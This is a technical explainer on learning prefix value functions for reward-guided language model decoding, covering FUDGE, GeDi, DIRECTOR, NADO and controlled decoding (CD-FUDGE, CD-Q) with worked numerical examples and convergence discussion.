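# Training prefix value functions for reward-guided language model decoding

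## What a prefix value is and why it has to be learned

Reward-guided decoding steers a large language model while it generates text, without changing the model's weights. A second model scores possible continuations of the partial response, and the decoding procedure uses those scores to favour words that are likely to lead to a finished response with a high reward. The reward comes from an outside measure, such as a safety classifier or a model of human preferences. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) contrast this approach with fine-tuning, which changes the weights to suit one reward. A fine-tuned model takes less computation to run, but it has to be trained again for each new reward. With a separate scorer, a developer can change or combine rewards without retraining the language model.

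The scores are hard to obtain because a reward is defined only for a finished response, but the decoder must choose the next word before the response is complete.

### Tokens, prefixes and late rewards

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. It then exponentiates these numbers and divides each result by the sum of the results to get the probability that each token comes next (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026). The decoder draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats until the model produces an end-of-sequence token or the response reaches a length limit. The base model, written π0, is the frozen model that supplies these probabilities. A prefix is the prompt plus the part of the response written so far.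 Hariri and colleagues represent all the responses to a prompt as a tree, with the prompt at the root, a prefix at every branching point and a finished response at every leaf.

The reward is a number assigned to a complete response. It can come from a hand-written rule or a neural network (*Don't throw away your value model!*, 2023). Mudgal and colleagues used both. One of their rewards was log(length / 1,024), with length measured in tokens, so a response of 1,024 tokens earned 0 and shorter ones earned less. Another came from a model they trained on pairs of responses ranked by people. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of 1 if a language model acting as judge labelled the whole response safe, and 0 if not. In each case, the tokens before the last one earn no reward of their own.

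Best-of-n gets around the delay by sampling n full responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. It doesn't need scores for unfinished text, but it has to finish all n responses before it can return one. Steering generation token by token, by contrast, requires a score for every prefix.

### The prefix value

The natural quantity to use is the prefix value, V, which is the average reward of finished responses if the base model writes the rest unguided. A rollout is a response, or the rest of one, sampled from a model to see what reward it earns. V(prefix) is therefore the average reward over all possible rollouts from that prefix, weighted by their probability under π0. With a 0/1 reward, V is the probability that the reward is 1, which for Einbinder and colleagues is the probability that the response will turn out safe.

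A prefix's value reflects how good the finished response is likely to be, which can differ from how good the text looks so far. A clumsy opening has a high value if the base model usually goes on to write a good response. Nikulkov (2026) also cautions against treating such scores as ratings of the partial text's quality in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*.

Values one token apart obey a simple identity:

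V(prefix) = the sum, over every token z, of π0(z | prefix) × V(prefix + z)

For a finished response, V is the reward. For an unfinished one, suppose we sort all the rollouts from a prefix by their first token. A fraction π0(z | prefix) of them begin with z, and the average reward in that group is V(prefix + z). The overall average, V(prefix), is therefore the mean of the V(prefix + z) values, weighted by π0(z | prefix). Mudgal and colleagues call this a Bellman identity, the term used in reinforcement learning. So when the base model writes alone, V may rise or fall with each token, but its expected value after the next token always equals its current value.

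A two-token example makes this concrete. The base model writes A with probability 0.8 or B with probability 0.2. It then writes a second token, which ends the response. The finished response earns reward 1 with probability 0.25 after A and with probability 0.75 after B; otherwise it earns 0. So:

- V(A) = 0.25
- V(B) = 0.75
- V(start) = 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35

Counting gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 rollouts, about 800 begin with A, of which 200 earn the reward, and about 200 begin with B, of which 150 earn it. That makes 350 rewards in 1,000 rollouts.

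### The guided next-token rule

The guided next-token rule turns scores into choices. It picks token z with probability proportional to

π0(z | prefix) × exp(β × score of prefix + z)

The guidance strength β controls how strongly the scores change the base model's probabilities, and β = 0 leaves them unchanged. KL divergence measures how far the guided model's output distribution has moved from the base model's. It is the average, over the guided model's output, of the logarithm of the guided model's probability divided by the base model's. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, with V as the score, the rule gives the best possible tradeoff at each token between value gained and KL divergence.

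In the example, A gets weight 0.8 × exp(0.25β) and B gets weight 0.2 × exp(0.75β). The table shows the result when the rule is applied to the first token and the base model generates the second without guidance.

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

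This rule depends only on the differences between the candidates' scores. If a scorer rated A at 0.45 and B at 0.95, both would be 0.2 too high, but the guided probabilities would still match those in the table, because the common factor cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. If it rated both at 0.35, which is the correct value of the start, the rule would change nothing. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) constructs a longer example of the second error. Its scorer gives every candidate the true value of the prefix before it, so the guided text has the same distribution as the base model's. Other decoding rules depend on the level of the scores. Einbinder and colleagues discard any candidate whose value falls below a fixed threshold, so adding 0.2 to every score would change which tokens survive.

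Mudgal et al. and Einbinder et al. write λ for the guidance strength. Rohatgi et al. use β for a temperature, the inverse of the β in this report, so a large β in their paper means weak guidance.

### Why exact calculation fails

In principle, we could use the one-step identity to compute V by starting from the reward of every finished response and working back up the tree. This is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens.

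In some artificial cases, the value of a prefix can be calculated without enumerating strings. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a reward of 1 for any string without a c. A prefix that has no c so far, with n letters still to come, has value (2/3) to the power n. Ordinary text has no such shortcut, because the base model's probabilities depend on the whole prefix and the reward often comes from another neural network whose output follows no simple formula. Rohatgi and colleagues conclude that a close relative of V, which averages the exponential of the reward, is typically intractable to evaluate.

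The obvious substitute is to sample rollouts from the prefix, score each finished response and take the mean. Hariri and colleagues list this as an option for cases where learned estimates are unreliable. The estimate is unbiased but takes a lot of compute. In the example, 75 rollouts from A would estimate V(A) with a standard error of 0.05. That would be precise enough to tell A from B, whose values differ by 0.5, but many pairs of candidate tokens in real text will differ by far less. Einbinder and colleagues allowed up to 40 candidates for each next token in the methods they compared. Running 75 rollouts for each of 40 candidates at each position of a 200-token response would take 600,000 rollouts and as many reward calls.

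A prefix scorer moves this work to training. It is a network that estimates the value of a prefix, and training on one prefix can improve its estimates for similar ones. Mudgal and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model as the scorer, while Einbinder and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the base model's internal activations. At generation time, running the scorer replaces the rollouts.

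### Why a reward model is not a substitute

Many developers already have a reward model, but its score on unfinished text is not a prefix value. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model scores a whole answer, while a value function estimates how much reward remains from the current point. The usual training loss for a reward model compares two finished responses using only the model's output at the last token of each. Nikulkov points out that this discards the outputs at all the earlier tokens. The loss therefore doesn't train those outputs to represent anything in particular.

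In the two-token example, a reward model trained this way has seen only two-token responses. It will still output a number for the token A alone, but nothing in its training pushes that number towards 0.25. The correct value depends on what the base model tends to write after A. Labels for finished responses contain that information only if the responses came from the base model, and the reward model can learn it only if training connects those responses to their prefixes.

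Cut-off text also has faults that a finished response lacks. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) gives the example of a response that stops in the middle of a word, which the reward model may score lower for being badly formed even though it is the better response. Nikulkov's tests show that ordinary reward models do poorly on half-finished responses, although *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) reports that they stay accurate when the text breaks off at the end of a complete thought.

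### Two kinds of training target

Training a prefix scorer is difficult because nobody can supply the true values of the training prefixes. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats the probability that a partial solution will reach the right answer as a hidden variable, with a limited number of sampled continuations as the only evidence about it. There are two basic ways to turn this evidence into a training signal.

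With Monte Carlo targets, the scorer learns to predict a response's final reward from each of its prefixes. If a rollout begins with A and earns 1, the target is 1 for both the start and A, though their true values are 0.35 and 0.25. These errors average out over many rollouts because the mean of the targets is the prediction that minimizes average squared error.

A bootstrapped target is the scorer's own estimate one or more tokens later. The real reward enters only at the end of the response. Once the scorer has learned values of 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, it can use the one-step identity to learn 0.35 for the start from those values and the base model's probabilities.

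### What to ask of each method

Methods for training prefix scorers differ in the text and labels they need, how accurate their scores are early in a response, and which model's behaviour their values describe.

Generating and labeling text takes most of the resources needed to train a prefix value function. For one dataset, Einbinder and colleagues sampled 24 responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and a judge model had to label all 120,000 responses. Every token in a response then had that response's label as its target. The researchers checked 280 of the judge's labels by hand and agreed with 256. A method that can learn from existing text or from fewer labels avoids much of this work, but the values it learns may be worse.

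Early accuracy matters because the first tokens determine which responses remain possible. Hariri and colleagues observe that once a search method has discarded every branch leading to a correct answer, no later computation can recover it. The guided rule only lowers a token's probability, but the effect is similar when β is large. Early prefixes also have the most text still unwritten, so their values rest on the least evidence. Small errors can also add up. Rohatgi and colleagues return to the three-letter model and overrate every prefix ending in *a* by a small fixed percentage, leaving the other scores exact. They sample each letter in proportion to its base probability times its score. The distribution of the resulting text differs from the correct one by an amount that grows with the square root of the text's length, until the two have little in common.

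The value of a prefix depends on which model writes the rest of the response, although the formula for V does not show this. Suppose a second model writes B with probability 0.5 and is otherwise the same as the base model in the example. The reward, V(A) and V(B) stay the same, but the value of the start is now 0.5. A scorer trained on text from one source learns the values for that source. Nikulkov notes that with a fixed dataset, the continuations follow the distribution of the training data. Guidance creates another mismatch, because V averages over the base model's unguided completions, whereas in use the rule usually keeps steering until the response ends. The quantity that fits guided decoding is the soft value, which is (1/β) times the logarithm of the average of exp(β × reward) over the base model's completions.

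## FUDGE: classifiers trained on cut-off text

The most direct way to build a prefix scorer is to collect finished texts with known rewards, cut each text at every position, and train a classifier to predict the whole text's reward from each prefix. *FUDGE* (Future Discriminators for Generation; Yang and Klein, 2021) did this with small classifiers.

### Multiplying by the chance of success

Yang and Klein considered attributes that a finished text either has or lacks, such as formality, so the reward is 1 or 0. They wanted to sample from the base model's own distribution, restricted to texts with the attribute. Sampling full responses and discarding the failures would do this, but if one response in a thousand passes, it takes about a thousand responses to get one. Bayes' rule gives the same distribution one token at a time:

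P(z | prefix, attribute) is proportional to π0(z | prefix) × P(attribute | prefix + z)

The base model supplies the first factor. The second factor is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, which equals V(prefix + z) if the base model writes the rest.

In the two-token example, A gets weight 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 and B gets 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. The weights add up to 0.35, so B's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.15/0.35 = 0.43. This matches the rollout counts, since 150 of the 350 rewarded responses in 1,000 rollouts begin with B. The average reward is 0.46 if the base model writes the second token unguided, but every response earns the reward if the decoder also applies the rule to that token using exact probabilities.

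This is the guided next-token rule with β = 1 and log V as the score. Using log V instead of V changes which errors matter. Adding 0.2 to both values makes no difference when the score is V, but here it lowers B's probability from 0.43 to 0.35. Halving both values has no effect with log V. Small absolute errors therefore matter when the attribute is rare, because a classifier that outputs 0.02 instead of 0.01 for a token doubles that token's weight. Yang and Klein note that a developer could strengthen the guidance by scaling the classifier's output. They chose not to because the result would no longer be the base model's distribution given the attribute.

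The classifier has to score each candidate token separately, so Yang and Klein ran it only on the 200 tokens that the base model rated most likely. In their topic experiment, the success score was 0.54 with 100 tokens, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400. The restriction saves a lot of computation, but the decoder can never pick a token outside this set, however high its value.

### One label for every prefix

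FUDGE gives each prefix the label of the full text. A formal sentence of 20 tokens yields 20 training examples, all labelled formal, including the one that contains only the first token. These labels are Monte Carlo targets. They work with both squared error and cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, because the best prediction under either is the average label for that prefix.

Because the label describes the finished text, the classifier learns to predict an outcome that may not yet be visible. Yang and Klein give the example of a line of poetry that had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. The guided model wrote "pretty" first, which let "clear" fall on that syllable.

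Developers also have to decide how much each prefix should count in the loss. If every prefix is a separate example, a 200-token text counts ten times as much as a 20-token one. *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (2025) avoids this by averaging the loss within each text. Deng and Raffel's *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no label with a reward between 0 and 1 and uses a squared loss. It weights each prefix in proportion to its length, according to *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024), so in a 100-token text the full text carries 2.0% of the weight and the first ten prefixes together carry 1.1%. A network with unlimited capacity would learn the same values without this weighting, but the weighting makes a small network fit the late prefixes better.

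### Three experiments from 2021

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on poetry, topic control and translation. Their classifiers were mostly three-layer recurrent networks (LSTMs) with 300 units per layer, far smaller than the 345-million-parameter GPT2-Medium, the base model for the first two tasks.

| Task | Text used to train the classifier | Measure | Base model | FUDGE | Another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
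| Finishing a couplet | 10 million samples from the base model | Share of correct second lines | 0 | 0.44 | 0.21 (fine-tuning) |
| Staying on topic | The same 10 million samples | Related words used per text | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.48 (PPLM) |
| Formal translation | English sentences labelled for formality | BLEU (overlap with reference translations) | 16.98 | 17.96 | 7.87 (style transfer) |

In the couplet task, the model completed the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets from its first line. The second line had to scan, rhyme and end a sentence. Yang and Klein trained a separate classifier for each condition and added their log-probabilities, which assumes that the conditions are independent. The training samples contained essentially no correct couplets. FUDGE's success rate was close to Shakespeare's 0.45, but only because the automatic checker rejected his loose rhymes and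 archaic pronunciations. FUDGE also made the text less fluent. An automatic grammar score fell from 0.52 to 0.44, and perplexity, which is higher for text to which a language model assigns lower probability, rose from 44 to 71.

In the topic task, a classifier predicted whether a given word would appear later in the text. Yang and Klein then counted related words that were not on the list used for guidance. On this measure, PPLM, an earlier method that uses gradients to adjust the base model's activations, scored 0.48. Human raters judged 45% of PPLM's texts to be on topic, compared with 74% of FUDGE's. Adding a fixed bonus to the topic words scored 0.14 and often produced repetitive text.

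The translation gains were smaller. The average formality score of the Spanish-to-English translations rose from 0.45 to 0.51. Rewriting the translations with a style-transfer model raised the score to 0.96, but it halved the BLEU score because the rewrites lost much of the original meaning.

### Whose continuations the classifier learns

The classifier's best prediction for a prefix is the fraction of training texts starting with that prefix that have the attribute. This equals V only if those texts continue as the base model would. In the two-token example, suppose people wrote the training texts, and 60% of their texts starting with A earned the reward, compared with 25% of the base model's. The classifier would learn 0.60 for A, which would raise A's weight to 0.48 and lower B's probability from 0.43 to 0.24. More text from the same people would not fix this, since 0.60 is the correct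 value for their writing.

How often the training texts reach a prefix matters less. If half of them began with B but continued as the base model does, the classifier would still learn 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. Selecting texts by label does change the values. With equal numbers of rewarded and unrewarded rollouts, the classifier would learn 0.38 for A and 0.85 for B, which puts B's probability at 0.36. Yang and Klein left their labels unbalanced but thought balancing would probably help. A developer who balances the data can correct the predictions afterwards by rescaling the odds, if the original proportions are known.

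In FUDGE's experiments, the poetry and topic classifiers were trained on samples from GPT2-Medium, so their scores approximate its prefix values. The formality classifier was trained on human-written sentences, without the Spanish source as input, so it estimated how often a sentence with a given opening is formal in that dataset. The translation model may finish the same opening differently. Mudgal and colleagues later removed this mismatch by training a FUDGE-style scorer by regression on rollouts from the base model.

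The score depends on which model wrote the continuations, and whether that is a fault depends on the score's purpose. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats this dependence as label noise because its goal is to judge whether each step of a solution is correct. A wrong step gets a high score if the model later corrects itself, and a correct step gets a low one if later reasoning fails. A prefix value should include both outcomes in its average, as long as the base model wrote the continuations.

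### Scoring the whole vocabulary at once

In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) had already avoided running a classifier on every candidate by training a class-conditional language model, which predicts the next token from the text so far and a code for the text's label. They run the model on the prefix twice, once with the code for the desired class and once with the code for the undesired class. They then use Bayes' rule to classify every token in the vocabulary from the two sets of probabilities.

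This method estimates the same quantity as FUDGE. In the two-token example, 200 of the 350 rewarded responses begin with A, as do 600 of the 650 unrewarded ones. An exact class-conditional model would therefore give A a probability of 0.57 in the rewarded class and 0.92 in the unrewarded class. Weighting these by the class proportions, 0.35 and 0.65, gives 0.20 and 0.60, so the chance of reward after A is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.60) = 0.25. The model accounts for later tokens indirectly, because an opening's frequency within a class counts every text in that class that begins with it.

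Krause and colleagues combined the ordinary language-modelling loss with a classification loss on complete texts. They also divided the log-probabilities by the length of the text and raised the classifier's output to a power above 1. The resulting score can steer text well, but it is no longer a calibrated probability. Their 345-million-parameter model guided one with 1.5 billion parameters at 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 without guidance. They trained the smaller model on film reviews and used it to control the tone of book passages. Comparing the two classes cancels the vocabulary common to all reviews, which may reduce the harm from mismatched training text, but the score still depends on how people continue positive and negative reviews.

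*DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) puts the classifier inside the language model. A second output layer produces a separate probability for every vocabulary token. One training run fits both layers, using ordinary text for the language model and labelled text for the classifier. A labelled text shows only one token at each position, so only one of the classifier's outputs gets a label there. An extra loss pushes the others towards 0.5, a neutral value, so they do not estimate what would happen if the model chose those tokens.

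On prompts taken from toxic comments, an independent classifier rated 90% of DIRECTOR's responses safe, compared with 63% for FUDGE and 61% for the unguided model. DIRECTOR also took 0.32 seconds per example, compared with 1.99 for FUDGE. But DIRECTOR's joint training changes the language model as well as adding a scorer. When Arora and colleagues froze the language model, the share of DIRECTOR's responses rated safe fell to 78%, so changing the language model accounted for much of the advantage. The comparison also limited FUDGE to ten candidate tokens per step.

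### Training on the base model's own samples

*Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) addresses the mismatch between the training text and the base model. Its method, NADO, samples full responses from the base model, labels each one with a rule or classifier, and gives that label to each of the response's prefixes. For a 0/1 reward, the scorer's training target is exactly V.

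NADO also adds a consistency term to the loss, which penalises the scorer when its values break the one-step identity for V. Meng and colleagues prove that if every score is within a factor of δ of the true value, the KL divergence between the ideal guided distribution and the actual one is below (2L + 2) × ln δ for a text of L tokens. If the scores also satisfy the identity exactly, the bound drops to 2 × ln δ, whatever the length. With δ = 1.1 and 100 tokens, the bound drops from 19.3 to 0.19. The accumulating error that Rohatgi and colleagues constructed is consistent with this, because their scorer breaks the identity. A trained network will satisfy the identity only approximately, so the tighter bound is a goal for training but isn't guaranteed for a finished scorer.

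Sampling from the base model works poorly when successes are rare, because nearly every label is then 0. NADO can instead draw samples from a partly trained guided model and weight each one by its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the guided model. This leaves the expected loss unchanged. When samples are too similar, the same kind of weighting allows sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities.

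Meng and colleagues repeated FUDGE's translation test, training NADO on 80,000 sampled translations, compared with about 105,000 training examples for FUDGE. NADO reached a BLEU score of 20.8 and a formality score of 0.54, compared with 18.0 and 0.51 for FUDGE. They attribute the gain to training on the base model's text, but NADO also uses the consistency term and takes the source sentence as input, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. In a separate ablation on writing sentences with required keywords, the consistency term kept text quality steadier over long training but had little effect on how many keywords appeared. *DiNADO* (2023) later identified flaws in NADO's original implementation and revised it.

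### Cutting preference pairs

Many datasets record only which of two responses a person preferred. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, adapted inherited labels to such data. They cut both responses to the same length i and trained a reward model with the usual preference loss:

−log σ(score of the winner's first i tokens − score of the loser's first i tokens)

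Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a score difference into a probability. The loss assumes that a prefix of the preferred response is itself preferred. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that people find partial responses hard to compare, and that most datasets contain no such comparisons.

The assumption is often false for individual pairs. In the two-token example, a response that starts with B beats one that starts with A with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 and loses with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.06; the rest are ties. Among the pairs with a winner, the label on the first token is wrong one time in ten. The scorer can still learn the right order. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the score difference reflects how often responses with one prefix beat responses with the other. Here B wins 90% of the pairs that have a winner, so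 it scores ln 9 = 2.2 higher than A. The true values differ by 0.5, so the same β gives much stronger guidance with these scores than with V.

Win rates are a problem because they depend on which comparisons the dataset contains. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three comparisons. The best response beats a middling one, which beats two poor responses. The best and poor responses share an opening that wins only one comparison in three, so the scorer prefers the middling response's opening.

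They conclude that a prefix's score should reflect its best possible completion. This is the wrong target if the base model writes the rest unguided, because a model that usually continues the shared opening badly should avoid that opening. In the two-token example, A and B can both lead to a reward of 1, so both would score 1 and the rule would give no reason to favour B. The stronger objection is that a dataset may pair an opening with poor responses far more often than the base model would write them.

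Training on prefixes still worked better than using an ordinary reward model trained on full responses. On summarisation, the 2024 method had an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for guidance from the ordinary model and 2.2 for best-of-10. The reward depended on the number of training prefixes. It was 1.64 with a sample the size of the original dataset and 2.32 with 1.5 times as many prefixes, but using three times the original number gave no further gain. On dialogue, the method scored −0.88, well below best-of-10 at 0.17.

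Other evidence suggests that the first half of each response is often enough to predict which one people will prefer. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, trained reward models on responses cut to a fixed fraction of their length and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference judgements. With one training dataset, accuracy was 75.9% for full responses, 76.4% for the first 40% of each response and 69.9% for the first 25%. With another, keeping only the first half raised accuracy from 66.0% to 72.2%. Because these tests measure how well the models judge benchmark responses, they don't show how accurately the models score prefixes. Even 25% of a long answer is far more text than a decoder has seen when it chooses the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues also warn that better benchmark scores from truncated data may reflect shallow cues that move a model further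 from what people value.

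## Controlled decoding: learning from final rewards or from the next token's value

Controlled decoding (CD) extends FUDGE from yes-or-no attributes to any numerical reward. Mudgal and colleagues train its scorer in two ways. The first keeps FUDGE's inherited labels, and the second takes nearly all its training targets from the one-step identity, which NADO used only as an extra penalty. In their 2023 preprint, they called the second method CD and treated FUDGE as a baseline. In the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024, they call the two scorers CD-FUDGE and CD-Q.

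### Deriving the guided rule

Mudgal and colleagues start with a single token. Suppose the decoder draws the next token from some distribution π instead of π0, and the base model then writes the rest unguided. The advantage of π is the average change in value:

advantage(π) = [sum over z of π(z) × V(prefix + z)] − V(prefix)

The base model's own advantage is 0, by the one-step identity. The cost of using π is its KL divergence from the base model at this token:

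KL(π, π0) = sum over z of π(z) × log(π(z) / π0(z))

The objective weighs one against the other:

J(π) = β × advantage(π) − KL(π, π0)

Everything except V(prefix) fits under one sum:

J(π) = [sum over z of π(z) × log(π0(z) × exp(β × V(prefix + z)) / π(z))] − β × V(prefix)

The numerator inside the logarithm is the weight that the guided next-token rule gives to z. Let W be the sum of these weights over the vocabulary, and let q(z) be z's weight divided by W, so that q is the rule's distribution. Replacing the numerator with W × q(z) gives

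J(π) = log W − β × V(prefix) − KL(π, q)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so J has a single maximum, at π = q.

In the two-token example with β = 2, A's weight is 0.8 × exp(0.5) = 1.32 and B's is 0.2 × exp(1.5) = 0.90, so B's probability is 0.90/2.22 = 0.40. The table compares this with other choices.

| Probability of B | β × advantage | KL divergence | J |
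|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (base model) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.100 | 0.028 | 0.072 |
| 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.223 | 0.077 |
| 1.00 | 0.800 | 1.609 | −0.809 |

Going from 0.40 to 0.50 increases the second column by another 0.10 but adds 0.12 in KL divergence. Always choosing B gives the highest reward but the worst J.

The 2023 preprint instead weights the two terms of the objective by (1 − b) and b, where b is written β in the preprint. The guidance strength is then (1 − b)/b.

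The derivation assumes that the decoder guides only one token. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that V is therefore not exactly the right score when the decoder guides the whole response.

### CD-FUDGE: every prefix predicts the final reward

Let S(prefix) be the scorer's current output. Ideally, training would minimise the squared difference between S and V, but V is unknown. CD-FUDGE puts the final reward r in its place. For a response of T tokens sampled from the base model, the loss is

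½ × sum over t from 1 to T of (S(prompt + first t tokens) − r)²

Every term has the same target. The factor of ½ only tidies the derivative.

Mudgal and colleagues prove that the gradient of this loss is an unbiased estimate of the gradient they would get from the true values. The reason is that, among base-model rollouts passing through a prefix, r averages V(prefix) by definition. The expected squared error at that prefix therefore splits into two parts:

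(S(prefix) − V(prefix))² + the variance of r among those rollouts

The variance doesn't depend on the scorer's weights, so it adds noise to individual gradients but nothing to their average.

Suppose the scorer gives A a score of 0.50, but the true value is 0.25. A rollout from A with reward 1 contributes a derivative of 0.50 − 1 = −0.50, and a rollout with reward 0 contributes +0.50. Three rollouts in four have reward 0, so the average derivative is 0.25, which is exactly S − V, and gradient descent lowers the score. The individual derivatives are noisy, however. Once the score has dropped to 0.30, their average is only 0.05, while their standard deviation across rollouts is still 0.43.

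The proof assumes that the continuations are sampled from the base model. Trained on the human-written texts from the FUDGE example, the same loss would raise a correct score for A to 0.60. The proof also assumes fresh samples. In a finite dataset, most long prefixes occur only once, and a large scorer trained repeatedly on the same rollouts can memorise each one's reward instead of learning an average.

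### CD-Q: the target is the scorer's own average

CD-Q uses the same squared error with a different target. For the prefix that ends at token t, the target is

- the sum over every token z of π0(z | prefix) × S(prefix + z), if the response continues after token t
- r, if token t ends the response

The first line is the right-hand side of the one-step identity, with the scorer's estimates in place of the true values. The loss uses the real reward only at the last token.

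CD-Q therefore does not regress on sampled returns. For an unfinished prefix, the target uses neither the response's final reward nor the token that actually came next. The training text determines only which prefixes the scorer is trained on.

Mudgal and colleagues based the CD-Q loss on the deep Q-network (DQN), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. DQN's target uses the value of the best next action, whereas CD-Q's target averages the values of the possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. In the two-token example, taking the maximum would give the start a value of 0.75, the value of B. Averaging gives 0.35, the base model's average reward without guidance.

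Suppose the scorer begins at 0.50 everywhere, and each round of training fits exactly the targets computed from the previous round's scores.

| Round | Finished responses | A | B | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

In CD-Q, the reward moves back one token per round. A 200-token response would need about 200 rounds if the scorer learned each prefix separately, though a network that generalises between similar prefixes can be faster. CD-FUDGE gives the first prefix a real reward from the first rollout. The 2023 preprint suggests speeding up CD-Q by training with FUDGE's targets at first and switching later.

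What CD-Q gains is a target without sampling noise. Once the scores for A and B are right, each of the following targets for the start averages 0.35:

- the final reward of a rollout, which is 0 or 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.48
- the score after one sampled next token, 0.25 or 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.20
- CD-Q's full average, which is 0.35 every time

Errors in the scores carry over into the full average. If the scorer still rates A at 0.35 instead of 0.25, the target for the start is 0.43, and more data at the start won't correct it. Later experiments with value augmented sampling, a 2024 method that blends the two kinds of target, are evidence against computing the exact average.

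### Reusing text that the base model did not write

The weights in CD-Q's target come from π0, so CD-Q can learn the base model's values from text by other writers. The target for A is still 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25, no matter how often the human writers continued well. The dataset only needs to contain both kinds of ending so the scorer can learn the reward of each. A developer can score the finished texts once, in advance.

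In exchange, the trainer needs the base model's probability for every token in the vocabulary, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide. One pass of a transformer over a finished text gives these probabilities at every position, so this takes much less compute than sampling new rollouts. The target also needs a score for every possible next token, and Mudgal and colleagues describe a scorer that returns all of these in a single call.

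The harder problem is tokens that the text never contains. The dataset has one next token at each position, but the average covers tens of thousands. If every text in the two-token dataset began with A, the scorer would never receive a target for B. Its guess for B would still affect the start's target, which would be 0.25 if the guess were 0.25 and 0.39 if it were 0.95. Because the average is weighted by probability, a token with probability 0.0001 can barely move it. The risk comes from tokens that the base model often chooses but the dataset's writers rarely did.

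Wang and Ueda (2021) deliberately produced a similar gap in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*. While training DQN on the game *Space Invaders*, they discarded a random half of the recorded moves, so many targets relied on scores that had no data of their own, and DQN's loss diverged. DQN is more vulnerable to this than CD-Q because it takes the maximum score, which favors scores that are too high.

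### What the convergence claims cover

Mudgal and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent on the CD-FUDGE loss converges to the best available scorer. The main assumption is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires that for some fixed μ > 0

½ × (length of the gradient)² ≥ μ × (current loss − lowest possible loss)

The gradient can then vanish only where the loss is lowest, so training can't stall at a poor solution.

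The proof relies on *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016), which also gives the convergence rate. If the step size shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, the expected excess loss after k steps is at most LC²/(2kμ²), where L bounds how quickly the gradient changes and C² bounds the average squared size of a single gradient. With a constant step size α, the excess loss settles at or below LC²α/(4μ) and need not reach 0.

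The assumption is too strong for the scorers in the experiments. Karimi and colleagues note that typical deep networks have points where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at its minimum. The scorer in controlled decoding is a transformer, so the theorem describes an idealised version of its training. The theorem comes closer to covering a linear scorer that takes a frozen model's activations as input, because least-squares regression satisfies the assumption.

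For CD-Q, Mudgal and colleagues point to a modification of DQN by Wang and Ueda that provably converges. Without it, training can diverge even on a fixed dataset. The scorer computes its own targets, and a network represents a prefix and the same prefix plus one token almost identically. An update that raises the shorter prefix's score therefore usually raises the longer one's too, and with it the target. If the target rises by 1.1 for every 1.0 the prediction rises, the gap between them widens with each step and both grow without bound.

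CD-Q's loss treats the target as a constant when computing the gradient, but the target still changes after every update because it is recalculated from the new weights. DQN computes its targets from a frozen copy of the network that it refreshes every few thousand steps, which makes training much steadier but doesn't rule out divergence.

Letting gradients flow through the target as well would give an ordinary loss that training could steadily reduce. But with the start at 0.50 and A and B already correct, part of each update would wrongly raise A and B toward the start's value. Wang and Ueda analysed this variant on simple chains of states. Its learning time grew with the square of the chain's length, whereas ordinary Q-learning's grew in proportion to the length. The variant hardly learned *Pong* or *Space Invaders*, although its loss was far smaller than DQN's.

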